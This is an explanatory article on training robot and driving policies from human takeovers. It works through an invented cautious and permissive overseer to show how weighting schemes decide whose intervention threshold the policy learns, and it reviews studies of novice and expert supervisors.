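# Training one policy from many overseers who intervene at different thresholds

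## How interventions train a policy, and how overseers can differ

Imitation learning methods build controllers for robots, vehicles and software agents from records of what people do. In interactive imitation learning, a person watches the machine work, takes over when it seems to be going wrong, and hands control back once things look right again. The machine then learns from what the person did. Training produces a policy, a rule (now usually a neural network) that maps what the machine observes to what it does. The person who watches is the overseer, though papers also use the terms expert, supervisor, teacher or demonstrator.

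A policy can have many overseers. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), for example, human operators watch several robots running the same policy, and a single policy update uses the takeovers from all of them. But overseers differ in how soon they step in, how well they judge what they see, and how good they are at the task. When their data is pooled, the policy's behavior ends up somewhere in the range of theirs, but it is not obvious where.

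Researchers describe such tasks as a series of moments. At each moment, the machine is in a state *s*, which is everything about the situation that matters for what comes next, and it takes an action *a*. A reward is a number that scores the immediate result. The action value, Q(s,a), is the total future reward to expect from taking action *a* in state *s* and following a given policy from then on. Suppose a learner driver is doing 50 km/h towards a red light. Accelerating does no harm in the first half second, so its immediate reward looks fine, but its action value is very low. People who train machines by intervention usually have no written reward function. The overseer instead acts on a mental estimate of something like Q.

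### Why demonstrations alone fall short

The simplest form of imitation learning is behaviour cloning. People do the task while their actions and the states they took them in are recorded, and supervised learning fits a policy to predict the action from the state. But when the policy runs, its own actions determine which states it reaches next. In driving, for example, a small error puts the car slightly off the line that the demonstrators drove. The training data contain fewer examples of that position, so the next error is likely to be larger, and the car soon reaches positions that no demonstrator visited.

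*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) quantifies this effect. If a policy picks a wrong action with probability ε per step on the states the demonstrator visited, and the task lasts T steps, the expected number of mistakes can grow as T²ε, because the policy has T chances to slip and, in the worst case, every step after a slip is also wrong. In some problems it does grow this fast. With ε at 1% and T at 100, a policy whose errors stayed separate would make one mistake on average. The T²ε bound is 100 mistakes in 100 steps, so it rules nothing out. More demonstrations of the same kind help less than one would hope, because a good driver seldom ends up half off the road and so rarely shows how to get back.

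The remedy in the same paper is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The first policy is trained on ordinary demonstrations. That policy then drives while the overseer labels each state it reaches with the action they would have taken there. These state-action pairs are added to the dataset, a new policy is trained on all of it, and the cycle repeats. In the general version, the machine carries out the overseer's action with probability β at each step and the policy's action otherwise, and β falls towards zero over the rounds.

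The expected extra cost is then about uTε, which grows in proportion to the length of the task, T, rather than to its square. Here ε is the error rate on the states that the policies themselves reach, and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the overseer takes over straight afterwards. That makes u a difference between two action values. It stays small when the overseer can get back on track within a few steps. Otherwise it may be as large as T, which brings back the quadratic growth. The advantage in the founding theorem therefore depends on an overseer who is good at recovering from mistakes.

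### Who holds the gate

In DAgger, a person labels states while the policy drives, so they turn a steering wheel that has no effect on the car. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argued in *HG-DAgger* that people need to feel the effect of their actions to act well, and that switching control back and forth between person and policy feels like a lagging machine and degrades the labels. In their method, called human-gated training, the person takes over when they think it necessary and keeps control until they choose to give it back.

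1. The policy acts while the overseer watches.
2. The overseer takes over. In *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026), which deals with robot hands, operators do so when they judge that carrying on would fail or breach a safety boundary, and software blends the hand's commands from machine to human over two seconds to prevent a jerk.
3. The computer records the correction, meaning the states and the overseer's actions during the takeover. Kelly and colleagues add only these stretches to the training data and leave out the steps at which the overseer sat and watched.
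4. The policy trains again on the old data plus the new corrections, and the next round begins.

A single formula describes who is in control. Let g(s), the gate, be 1 in states where the overseer is in control and 0 in all others. The combined system then behaves like this:

**behaviour in state s = g(s) × overseer's policy + (1 − g(s)) × machine's policy**

Since g is either 0 or 1, the formula switches between the overseer's actions and the policy's instead of blending them. Kelly and colleagues define g through a "permitted set" of states that the overseer considers safe, with g equal to 0 inside the set and 1 outside it. They also point out that the overseer sees the full situation while the policy receives only sensor data, so a person may take over because of something the policy cannot detect. Current work still writes the switch in nearly the same way. For example, *Easy-IIL* (Zhang,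 Tang and colleagues, 2026) does so for a robot arm.

A human gate requires somebody to watch all the time, which is a heavy burden with one robot and hardly practical with a hundred. In robot-gated training, a program instead calls a person when some measure crosses a set threshold. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) uses an estimate of how far the robot's action would differ from the supervisor's, and *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) uses a drop or a stall in the estimated progress of the task. Individual overseers no longer decide when to take over, but somebody still has to choose the threshold, and that choice determines how cautious the gate is. According to *TimelyDAgger* (2026), work on robot gates concentrates on whether a person needs to step in and rarely studies timing as a separate factor.

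*Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning, sorts interactive imitation into the same three routes: asking the expert for labels, letting the robot request help, and letting the person take control. Each route balances coverage, safety and human effort differently. The survey treats how much weight to give each recorded sample as a separate choice, and warns that pooling corrections helps only if they are accurate and cover the failures that matter.

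### Three ways in which overseers differ

The gate formula includes only one overseer, as does most of the literature. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau, 2026), a review of imitation learning for scheduling and routing problems, describes the conventional setting as a single expert, typically an optimal one, whom the learner treats as correct in every state. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) observes that interactive methods generally assume near-optimal corrections, and sets out to relax that assumption. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) explicitly leaves differences between experts to future work.

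With several overseers, the formula needs a separate gate and policy for each one, so Anna has her own gate and corrections, and Ben has his. Correction quality is part of the overseer's policy. The other two differences are easy to confuse because both are part of the gate.

Spencer and colleagues model the gate as a region of states and actions that the overseer regards as good enough. The overseer leaves the machine alone while it stays in that region, even if they would have acted differently, and takes over as soon as it leaves. An overseer's intervention threshold is how bad things must look before they step in, so a cautious overseer has a lower threshold and a smaller good-enough region than a permissive one. Sensitivity is how well the overseer distinguishes situations that need a takeover from those that do not, whatever their threshold.

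Suppose two driving instructors, Anna and Ben, each supervise a learner through the same 100 approaches to a junction. Without help, 20 of the approaches would end badly and 80 would be fine. Anna brakes in 19 of the 20 bad approaches and 20 of the 80 harmless ones, so she misses 5% of the dangers and interrupts 25% of the harmless approaches. Ben brakes in 15 of the 20 and 4 of the 80, so he misses 25% and interrupts 5%. We would expect roughly this pattern if they read the road equally well but differed in how sure of trouble they need to be before braking. A third instructor, Carla, brakes in 15 of the 20 and 20 of the 80, so she misses as many dangers as Ben and interrupts as many harmless approaches as Anna. Asking her to be more careful would only swap one kind of mistake for the other, because her problem is sensitivity, the ability to tell dangerous approaches from harmless ones.

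How well the three of them brake is a separate matter. Luo and colleagues model willingness to intervene and skill separately in the simulated overseers they use for testing. Each overseer has a threshold, δ, which sets how much worse the machine's action must be, in action value, before the overseer is willing to step in. Each also has a value function for judging the machine and a policy for acting once in control. The judgement can be much better than the policy, just as many people can see that a robot is about to drop a cup but can't steer its hand themselves.

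The three are separate in principle, but they interact. Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes right before a collision. A policy that copies this learns to slam on the brakes, when it should learn to avoid the situation in the first place. The driver may be skilled but have no better option after taking over so late. In recorded data, a high threshold can therefore look like poor correction quality. Zhang and colleagues note that tiredness can degrade an overseer's corrections, so quality also varies within one person.

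### What averaging can and cannot remove

Suppose Anna starts braking for a junction 40 metres before the line on average, and Ben 20 metres before it. Each varies from one occasion to the next with a standard deviation of 6 metres, so the distance on any one occasion is the sum of a personal average and a random slip. The slips largely cancel over 100 recordings of each instructor, and the uncertainty about each average shrinks to 0.6 metres (6 divided by the square root of 100). The 20-metre gap between Anna and Ben does not shrink with more recordings, which only measure it more precisely.

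A policy that fits a single average to the pooled recordings would brake at 30 metres, a distance neither instructor uses. If Anna supplied three quarters of the recordings, it would brake at 35. We should expect such an imbalance under a human gate, because the person who steps in more often also records more corrections. The policy's caution then depends partly on who happened to work the most shifts and who intervened most readily.

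The remedy for random slips is more labels. Gawas and colleagues describe the standard method, which takes a majority vote or an average of several labels for the same state to reduce the effect of any one expert's error. This works for both misjudged takeovers and clumsy corrections, provided the overseers don't all err in the same direction. Averaging also requires that the average of two good answers be good. Gao and colleagues mention a cup that one person grasps by the handle and another by the rim. A grasp halfway between the two may fail to hold the cup.

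Averaging over many overseers does not remove errors they all share, so these need a different treatment. Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, start from the finding that people respond late and then overreact. To correct for this, their algorithm for adjusting a car's speed extends each pedal intervention backwards along the road, by at most three seconds of driving, and then takes the mean of the driver's speed and the system's own. *Learning from Fleet Experience* uses a cruder filter to limit the influence of hesitation and abrupt movements around the moment of takeover. It trains only on stretches of action that a human supplied from beginning to end.

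Bad corrections call for less weight, or for a method that does not copy them. *ROVE* (2026), on humanoid robots, treats corrections as mixed in quality from the outset. Luo and colleagues go further and learn from the fact that a takeover happened. They give the step just before a takeover a reward of −1 and all other steps 0, then use reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, to look for behaviour that avoids takeovers. A clumsy overseer does much less harm under this method. But the signal comes entirely from when the overseer chooses to step in, so the policy inherits that overseer's threshold. If Anna's and Ben's data were pooled, most of the −1 rewards would come from Anna's takeovers.

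Of the ways instructors can differ, threshold is the hard one to treat as an error, because two instructors can have different thresholds without either being wrong. Schwager and colleagues cite an earlier study of ordinary driving in which the most common reason for overriding the system was that drivers personally preferred something else, in situations the system was built to handle. The researchers decided against standard interactive imitation partly because it works well only with consistent interventions by an expert, which average drivers do not provide.

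Grading overseers on a single scale of skill does not help either. *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu et al., 2026) gives each demonstrator one number, the probability that one of their recorded actions comes from the best policy. It assumes that all demonstrators draw on the same good behaviour and the same bad behaviour in different proportions. This suits people who differ in competence, but Anna and Ben are both competent and disagree about how much risk to let pass. A single score can only rank one above the other or call them equal. To represent their disagreement, a model needs a separate threshold for each person, and someone then has to decide which threshold the policy should follow.

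## A worked example: a cautious and a permissive overseer train one car

An invented example lets us work out whose threshold a policy ends up with. Anna and Ben now take separate shifts supervising one learner car. At each step the car faces a risk drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. It can proceed or brake, and its first policy always proceeds. Both overseers read the risk perfectly and correct the car by braking for one step, so only their thresholds differ. Anna steps in when the risk is above 0.2, and Ben steps in when it is above 0.6. A silence is a step at which the overseer watches and does nothing.

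Each of them watches 100 steps:

| Risk | Steps per overseer | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 20 | silent | silent |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | 40 | brakes | silent |
| 0.6 to 1 | 40 | brakes | brakes |

Anna intervenes 80 times and Ben 40 times, so Anna supplies two thirds of the corrections in half the hours. They disagree only about the band from 0.2 to 0.6, where the car's behavior depends on how the training treats their data.

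Real operators can differ by as much. In a test in *I3L* (2026), three people with different amounts of experience each corrected a robot arm learning to hang up mugs. After the first round, interventions took up 16.1%, 34.6% and 16.4% of their recordings. In a pool of equal-length recordings from all three, the second person would supply about half of the corrections. That person may have been more cautious or just slower at correcting, since the share depends on how long interventions last as well as how many there are.

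### Cloning only the corrections

HG-DAgger trains on demonstrations and corrections, but not on moments when the overseer lets the car continue. Suppose the demonstrations cover only quiet roads, where the risk is below 0.2. (Without demonstrations, every label would be "brake" and the car would never move.) The disputed band then holds 40 labels, all of them "brake" and all from Anna. Ben let the car continue in 40 such moments, but the training data leave these out, so the policy learns to brake when the risk is above 0.2.

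Changing how Anna and Ben split the hours makes little difference. If Anna works only 5 hours in every 100, there are fewer labels in the band, but they are still all hers, because Ben adds none in the other 95. Anna only needs to work long enough to give the policy a pattern it can learn.

This rule is still in use, for example in *Learning from Fleet Experience*. When many operators train one policy, we expect those who step in soonest to determine what it does in doubtful cases. But the paper's system stores each successful run in full and marks every frame as human or machine, so someone could later use the stretches where no operator stepped in.

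### Counting silence as approval

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) point out in *MILE* that most interactive methods ignore the steps without an intervention, although these also carry information about how well the machine is doing. The simplest way to use these steps is to treat the car's action at each one as a demonstration. The disputed band then holds 40 "brake" labels from Anna and 40 "proceed" labels from Ben, a tie. If one of them works longer, that person's labels outnumber the other's and decide the outcome, much as in a majority vote among people who rate chatbot answers.

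Many methods give interventions extra weight, which shifts the balance. Let *p* be Anna's share of the hours and *w* the number of silences that one intervention counts for. The total weight on braking in the band is then proportional to *wp*, and the weight on proceeding to 1 − *p*. A policy that picks the heavier label brakes when *wp* is greater than 1 − *p*, which means:

**p > 1 / (1 + w)**

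With equal weights, Anna needs more than half of the hours. With *w* = 3, anything over a quarter is enough.

Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, introduced a weighting of this kind called Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR). They keep the silences because a policy retrained without them can change so much that it makes new mistakes. They give interventions extra weight because people tend to step in at bottlenecks, such as when a robot has to fit a coffee pod into a narrow slot. The weight is the number of silent steps divided by the number of intervention steps, so each kind gets half of the total weight. If a quarter of all steps are interventions, *w* is 3.

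Under this weighting, 1/(1 + *w*) equals the share of steps that are interventions, so the car follows Anna in the disputed band when her share of the hours exceeds that share. In the example, 120 of the 200 steps are interventions, so IWR would give an intervention less weight than a silence, and the car would follow Ben. A robot that mostly works needs far fewer interventions. If they make up 5% of the steps, someone as cautious as Anna needs little more than 5% of the hours to set the car's behaviour in the band. As the policy improves, the most cautious overseer therefore needs a smaller share of the hours.

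The experiments with IWR did not test this, because each operator trained a separate policy. Operators used a smartphone to take over a simulated robot arm, and each method went through three rounds of corrections. On a threading task with one operator, IWR reached a success rate of 87.3%, compared with 75.3% for corrections only and 74.7% for all steps at equal weight. On a coffee-making task, Mandlekar and colleagues averaged the results from three operators, and IWR reached 87.5% against 69.6% for corrections only. IWR also did well on the data that the rival method had collected (85.6% on the coffee task), so most of the gain came from the weighting. These results show that the method works for several people one at a time.

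### Discarding the moments before a takeover

*Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany et al., 2022) refined the weighting in a system called Sirius, which divides the data into demonstrations, interventions, the steps just before an intervention, and all other autonomous steps. Interventions get half of the training weight, and demonstrations keep the share they have in the data. The 15 steps before each intervention get zero weight, because the operator took about two seconds to react and the robot was probably already making a mistake during that time.

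In an invented recording of 1,000 steps, 100 are demonstration steps, 150 are intervention steps, 90 come just before a takeover and 660 are ordinary. Under this weighting, each intervention step counts 3.3 times (500 divided by 150). The 660 ordinary steps share the remaining 400 units of weight, so each counts about 0.6 times. One intervention step therefore counts as much as 5.5 ordinary steps, and a cautious overseer who supervises just over 15% of the hours outweighs the permissive one.

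The zero weight pushes in the same direction. On a real road, risk tends to climb gradually, so a car that reaches 0.6 on Ben's shift has usually just passed through 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 while Ben watched without intervening. He was tolerating the risk, but in the recording this looks the same as a slow reaction, so Sirius would drop many of the moments when Ben approved of the disputed band by not intervening.

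Liu and colleagues' best method for saving storage capped the store at 500 runs and deleted the runs with the fewest interventions first. It performed at least as well as keeping every run. If the store held both overseers' runs, most of the deleted ones would be Ben's, because he intervenes less.

Sirius worked well for training a robot from one person. Across two simulated and two real assembly and packing tasks, its policies succeeded 8% more often than the best earlier methods in simulation and 27% more often on real robots. Success was highest when interventions made up half of the weight, and it fell when they made up more or less. That is a good reason to choose one half, but with several overseers that choice also determines how many hours a cautious person needs to prevail. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that each task had a single operator, whose skill and tolerance for risk may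 have affected the results.

They also measured human workload as the share of steps that were interventions, and this share fell from round to round. It is harder to interpret when overseers change, because replacing Anna with Ben would halve the number of interventions without any change to the car. Gao and colleagues warn that fewer interventions do not mean improvement if failures go up.

Some later systems are robot-gated. *ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) compares a robot's run so far with the human demonstrations and calls an idle operator when the two differ too much. The program sets the alarm level from earlier successful runs and adjusts it after misses and false alarms. Over four tasks, the alarm was right nearly 95% of the time. The system raised the success rate more than four times as much as earlier human-gated methods did, and reduced the need for intervention more than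 twice as much. With such a system, Anna and Ben would have to agree on an alarm level to settle the disputed band.

### Silence as a limit on cost

Copying silences treats "I let that pass" as "I would have done that". Ben may let the car proceed at a risk of 0.5 and still have nothing against braking there. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, in *Learning from Interventions*, avoid this confusion in their method, Expert Intervention Learning (EIL). A program learns a cost for every action in every state, and the policy picks the cheapest action. Higher is worse here, the reverse of an action value. The recordings put constraints on this cost, with *B* as a fixed limit:

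- While the overseer is silent, the car's action costs at most *B*.
- In the last stretch before a takeover, the car's action costs more than *B*.
- During a correction, the overseer's action costs less than any alternative.

Training then looks for costs that violate these constraints as little as possible. In the later journal version, Spencer and colleagues add that the cost only has to separate good enough behavior from bad, and need not predict future reward the way a true action value does.

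In the disputed band, Ben's silences imply that the cost of proceeding is at most *B*, while Anna's takeovers imply that it is above *B*, so these constraints conflict. Anna's corrections also require braking to have a lower cost than proceeding, and nothing in Ben's data contradicts that, because his silences contain no comparison between actions. Braking is therefore the lowest-cost action in the band however the conflict is resolved, and EIL arrives at Anna's threshold even though it uses all of Ben's silences.

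Learning from periods without intervention did improve the car's driving in EIL's main test. One person supervised a one-tenth-scale car learning to take a sharp right turn. Plain behaviour cloning never produced a policy that avoided collisions, even with 1,680 steps of human driving. EIL needed 311 human steps out of 1,120. HG-DAgger needed only 223 out of 560, but its final policy weaved. Its steering scored 0.0217 on a measure of jerkiness, compared with 0.0135 for EIL and 0.0114 for the human driver. Spencer and colleagues attribute this to HG-DAgger's training on sudden recoveries. EIL also learned from the smooth stretches in which nobody intervened.

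That works only if the overseer steps in when something is wrong. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) tested EIL on a simulated highway with people who often reacted late. The resulting policy drove the fastest of those compared and crashed or left the road in every run, compared with 85% of runs for HG-DAgger's policy. On a roundabout and at an intersection, however, EIL did about as well as HG-DAgger.

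Their own method asks the overseer, after each takeover, to rate how bad things had got, from 1 (a minor mistake) to 4 (too late to prevent a crash). The program treats this rating as the overseer's threshold at the time, and learns costs by comparing stretches of driving. It counts a stretch that led to a takeover as worse than one that did not, but only if the threshold for the first was at least as high as for the second. On the highway, this cut the rate of crashes and road departures to 34%.

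Zhu and colleagues designed the scale for lapses of attention, but it also works for Anna and Ben. If Ben takes over in one place and Anna doesn't in another, the first is surely riskier. If Anna takes over and Ben doesn't, we can't tell which place is riskier, since Anna may have braked at 0.3 while Ben didn't intervene at 0.5. The method leaves that comparison out, so the overseers' data don't conflict. But it still clones every correction, and only Anna has made corrections in the disputed band.

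### Penalising interventions

Reinforcement learning can treat an intervention as something to avoid. Say that the car gains *G* for each step it proceeds and loses *L* each time somebody intervenes, while braking earns nothing. In the disputed band an intervention follows only if Anna is on shift, which has probability *p*. Proceeding is then worth *G* − *Lp* on average, so the car proceeds only if:

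**G > L × p**

If the penalty for an intervention is ten times the reward for a step of progress, the car follows Anna's threshold once she works a tenth of the hours. With no task reward, as in RLIF, *G* is zero, so the car follows her threshold for any positive *p*. One cautious overseer who works only occasional shifts then sets the threshold for everybody, at least if the training is thorough enough to pick up a rare penalty.

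Without a task reward, the car can also easily avoid interventions by never leaving the garage. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, show the same problem with a simulated moon lander. Their simulated overseer stepped in only when the craft came down too fast near the ground. Under RLIF, the craft learned to avoid interventions by staying away from the ground.

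They attribute this to how much the interventions narrow the choice of policy. If the overseer objects to every departure from the best action, only the best policy avoids intervention, but if the overseer objects only to one bad action in one state, a huge number of policies avoid it, most of them useless. A cautious overseer therefore gives the learner more information. When Pronovost and colleagues varied the threshold, RLIF did well with strict overseers and got worse as the overseers became more lenient.

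The remedy is to start from an existing policy that is already somewhat competent at the task and add a penalty for moving away from it. With this change, the lander landed, and the method improved on its starting policy over a wide range of thresholds. All the overseers in these experiments were programs. In the car example, a starting policy that tends to proceed would act like a small *G*, and the size of the extra penalty would determine how much of Anna's caution the car learns.

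### When anyone may take over

So far Anna and Ben have worked separate shifts. If they ride together, each with a brake pedal, Anna always brakes first, at 0.2. The team's threshold is therefore that of its most cautious member, and adding people can lower it but never raise it.

This happens even if everybody is equally cautious, as long as their reactions vary from moment to moment. If five people watch the same step and each has an independent 10% chance of intervening, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. With ten people, it is 65%. These chances would be lower if everyone responded to the same cues, and would stay at 10% if they always reacted together. No weighting can correct this afterwards, because once Anna has braked, we can no longer tell from Ben's inaction whether he would have let the car go on.

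### Slow cars and early takeovers

In this example, the overseers intervene only to prevent danger, but people may also intervene when a machine is too slow. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm and found that they tended to step in when progress had stalled for a while. Ben might well take over from a car that brakes at a risk of 0.3 and drive on. The disputed band would then contain corrections from both overseers.

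This also changes the result for penalties. If Anna always intervenes when the car proceeds in the band, and Ben always intervenes when it brakes there, the average penalty is *Lp* for proceeding and *L*(1 − *p*) for braking. With no task reward, the car now follows whoever works more than half the hours. The cautious overseer can dominate with an occasional shift only if nobody intervenes when the car brakes.

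The example's second simplification is that risk does not depend on what the overseers do. On a real road, if Anna brakes at 0.2, the car never reaches 0.7 on Anna's shift, so only Ben's shifts can show it how to recover from there. Spencer and colleagues tested the effect of the threshold in simulation, using a programmed overseer. The car learned best when the threshold was in the middle. A very strict overseer had to do more of the driving and kept the car out of varied situations it could have learned from, while a very lenient one gave it too little help.

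A result from Zhu and colleagues seems to point the other way. They trained a simulated humanoid on equal amounts of expert data from early, average and late takeovers, and the early data gave the best policy, with a reward of 4,165 against 3,714 and 3,343. But their early overseer still waited for errors to add up, and because the amounts of data were equal, the comparison leaves out the extra work that early takeovers cause. Both results are consistent with takeovers working best when they are fairly early but not immediate.

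The kind of correction also matters. Gao and colleagues distinguish protective withdrawals from demonstrations of how to recover, and recommend recording the type of each correction. Anna's braking at 0.3 would be a withdrawal, and Ben's at 0.7 is closer to a recovery. Recoveries are scarce in ordinary intervention data. *RaC* (2025) counted three frames of continuing the task for every frame of recovery, and ten in later rounds. Its protocol, in which operators deliberately record recoveries, kept that ratio between one and two.

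*Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) describes a way to recover some of the information lost when an operator takes over early. While the operator drives, the policy keeps predicting what it would have done, and the program pairs these rejected actions with the ones the operator took. Where the rejected actions would have led remains unknown. Ben creates no such pairs when he doesn't intervene, so only Anna's judgement would count in the disputed band.

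Another option is to tell people when to step in. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) found that letting a robot explore within safe limits often worked better than frequent guidance. Under its protocol, the operator does the whole task for the first three to five attempts, then holds back even when the robot goes badly astray. The operator steps in early only after the same error has happened twice in the same place. Operators could not follow this strictly in practice, and one person did all the online training to keep it consistent.

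## Novices and experts supervising the same robot

Anna and Ben had fixed thresholds, but a real person's threshold may depend on experience. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, tested this by showing 27 people the same recordings of a simulated robot exploring four tunnels. The robot had to cover as much ground as possible before time ran out. Participants watched its camera pictures and a map that grew as it drove, and could intervene by placing a waypoint, a spot on the map for the robot to drive to. They could intervene once per tunnel, which ended the run. Everyone saw the robot do the same things up to that moment, so differences in timing came from the participants.

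Each tunnel contained a planned failure. In the third tunnel, the robot turned back into a long passage it had already explored. In the other three, it got stuck. Eleven participants were novices with little or no experience of AI or robotics, eleven were intermediates who knew some robotics but had never used this simulator, and five were experts who had used it for one to five years.

### When they stepped in

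Jiang and colleagues found that novices stepped in earlier than intermediates and experts (F(2,96) = 5.35, p = 0.006, partial eta squared = 0.10). F compares the differences between the three group averages with the differences among interventions from the same group in the same tunnel. If experience made no difference, F would be close to 1, and the probability of getting an F of at least 5.35 by chance would be 6 in 1,000, which is the p-value.

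Experience accounts for about 10% of the variation in timing that remains after removing differences between tunnels, as measured by partial eta squared. The other 90% is variation among people with similar experience, or within one person from tunnel to tunnel. The published sums of squares imply that novices stepped in at most about 70 seconds earlier on average, while timings within one group and tunnel had a standard deviation of over 100 seconds. Knowing that someone is a novice therefore doesn't help much in predicting when they will step in.

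The p-value is probably too low. The 96 in the brackets is the residual degrees of freedom, the number of independent pieces of information left for estimating chance variation. It equals 108 interventions (27 people times four tunnels) minus 12 averages (three groups times four tunnels), so the analysis seems to treat the interventions as if 108 different people had made them. But someone who steps in early in one tunnel may well do so in the next. Comparing groups of people leaves only 24 degrees of freedom (27 people minus three group averages).

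If each person's four timings were unrelated, the same F with 24 degrees of freedom would give p = 0.012. If the timings are correlated, as they would be if each person had a stable threshold, F also shrinks by a factor of 1 + 3*r*, where *r* is the correlation. A correlation of 0.2 is enough to raise p above 0.05.

Novices' timings also looked less spread out than those of the more experienced participants, but the difference in spread was not statistically significant (Levene's test), so it describes only this sample.

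The design leaves other doubts about timing. With only five experts, one or two unusual people could move the group's average a lot. The researchers assigned the groups after the study from participants' own accounts of their experience, so who counted as an expert was partly a matter of judgement. Participants could also intervene only once, which gave them a reason to wait in case something worse happened, and experts may have been more aware of what could still go wrong.

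Jiang and colleagues also found that intermediates and experts stepped in closer to the "right" moment, which the researchers set at ten seconds after the robot got stuck at the planned failure point. The designer of the scenarios chose that moment, so the result partly shows that experienced people agree with each other. We can't learn much about sensitivity from the study because every tunnel contained a failure. Measuring sensitivity would also require runs in which the robot hesitates but nothing goes wrong.

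### What their help achieved

To find out whether the interventions helped, the researchers ran the simulation onwards from each waypoint and measured the area the robot covered. It covered more ground after help from intermediates and experts than when it drove alone. After help from novices, the difference was not significant (p = 0.13), and some novices reduced the area covered.

These comparisons are weaker than they look. The degrees of freedom imply that the robot drove each of the four tunnels alone only once, and with a baseline of four runs, the study could easily have missed a real benefit from novices' help. Jiang and colleagues also report p-values below 0.001 for the better results of intermediates and experts, which are hard to reconcile with the p-value of 0.036 from their overall test of the same data.

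Experts' help may have worked better because of the direction of their waypoints. Most people placed waypoints close to the robot whatever their experience, but experts used them to steer it away from trouble. In the first tunnel, novices and intermediates directed it into the narrow passage.

In this sample, the people who stepped in earliest also gave the least useful corrections. Nobody trained a policy on these interventions, but one that cloned only the corrections would learn what to do in the earliest doubtful moments mostly from novices, for the same reason that the car learned to brake from Anna.

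In the third tunnel, the robot did better without help. It ran well until close to the end, when it took a wrong turn that only a few participants noticed and corrected. Most interventions there seem to have interrupted a robot that was doing fine, and RLIF would have penalised that good behaviour.

Novices were not aware of the problem. On a ten-point scale, they rated their confidence in their interventions at 7.0 on average, compared with 4.2 for intermediates and 6.8 for experts. Only 19 of the 27 people gave ratings. The paper reports an F of 23.29 for this difference, but its averages and standard deviations imply an F of about 9. The difference would be significant either way. Weighting overseers by their self-rated confidence would give novices slightly more weight than experts.

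### Waiting for the robot to recover

The participants' comments suggest why experts waited. Novices mostly reacted to visible signs, such as a robot that had stopped (as in *Q-OIL*) or was close to a wall. Experts wanted to give the robot time to recover on its own. One thought afterwards that it would have returned to the most efficient route if given a little more time. An intermediate participant made it a rule to wait 10 to 20 seconds, because the robot sometimes freed itself in that time.

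This means that a threshold can contain a forecast. Let *h* be the overseer's estimate of the chance that the robot will recover without help, *D* the loss if it does not, and *C* the cost of stepping in. A simple rule is then to intervene when:

**(1 − h) × D > C**

A novice and an expert who care equally about safety, and differ only in what they think the robot will do, can step in at different times. If *D* is 10 and *C* is 3 for both, a novice who gives a stuck robot a 50% chance of recovering expects to lose 5 by waiting. That is more than *C*, so the novice steps in. An expert who puts the chance at 80% expects to lose only 2, and waits. If the robot still hasn't moved half a minute later, the expert may lower the estimate to 60%. The expected loss is then 4, so the expert steps in too.

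Overseers' disagreements about the weights *C* and *D* are partly a matter of taste. But *h* is a prediction, so engineers can check it by letting a simulated robot carry on and counting how often it recovers. They could then correct a novice's forecast without overruling the novice's attitude to risk. An expert's forecast can also become outdated, because each round of training changes the robot.

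But the evidence for this explanation is weak. Intermediates also waited, though they had never worked with this simulator. They were the least confident group, so some may have held back because they doubted their help would do any good. Timing alone does not show which reason applied. Asking people during the run how likely the robot was to recover would be a more direct test.

Most participants said they would rather have the robot ask for help than decide for themselves when to step in. Jiang and colleagues describe this preference as stronger among novices, but the effect of experience was not significant.

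They also cite an older result consistent with their own. As they summarise it, *An Adjustable Autonomy Paradigm For Adapting To Expert-Novice Differences* (Lewis, Tastan and Sukthankar, 2013) found that novices gave stop commands more often than experts. But the operators in that study were steering a team of robots that had to carry objects without dropping them, so someone might stop a robot because steering is hard rather than because the robot is about to make a mistake. Lewis and colleagues responded to such differences by adjusting the robots' autonomy to the operator's skill.

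### Air traffic controllers who step in sooner

Experience can also lower the threshold for intervening. In *Modelling the Human Air Traffic Controller, Part 1*, Loft, Bolland and colleagues (2007) showed pairs of converging aircraft to 13 controllers with an average of 15 years in the job and to seven trainees with one year of training. Participants judged whether they would intervene to ensure the required minimum separation of 5 nautical miles. Both groups always intervened when the aircraft were on course to pass closer than that. When the aircraft were on course to pass at a safe distance, the experienced controllers were more likely to intervene than the trainees.

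Loft and colleagues also explain this by how controllers forecast an aircraft's position. Wind, load and other conditions change an aircraft's speed, and experienced controllers allow for more of this variation. In their model, an experienced controller assumes that each aircraft may fly up to about 2% faster or slower than its current speed, and a trainee assumes 1%. Both intervene if any speeds in their range would bring the aircraft too close together. An aircraft flying at 480 knots covers 120 nautical miles in 15 minutes, so the experienced controller allows for an error of 2.4 miles in its position and the trainee for 1.2. The model fitted both groups' answers closely, but this is only weak support because the purpose of the study was to calibrate the model.

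Bisseret (1981), as summarised by Loft and colleagues, found that only 30% of the aircraft pairs on which experts intervened would really have come too close. The experts therefore had a lower threshold than trainees and, on this measure, poorer sensitivity, meaning they were worse at telling conflicts from harmless encounters. Bisseret suggested that they preferred to intervene cautiously rather than spend valuable time on precise calculations.

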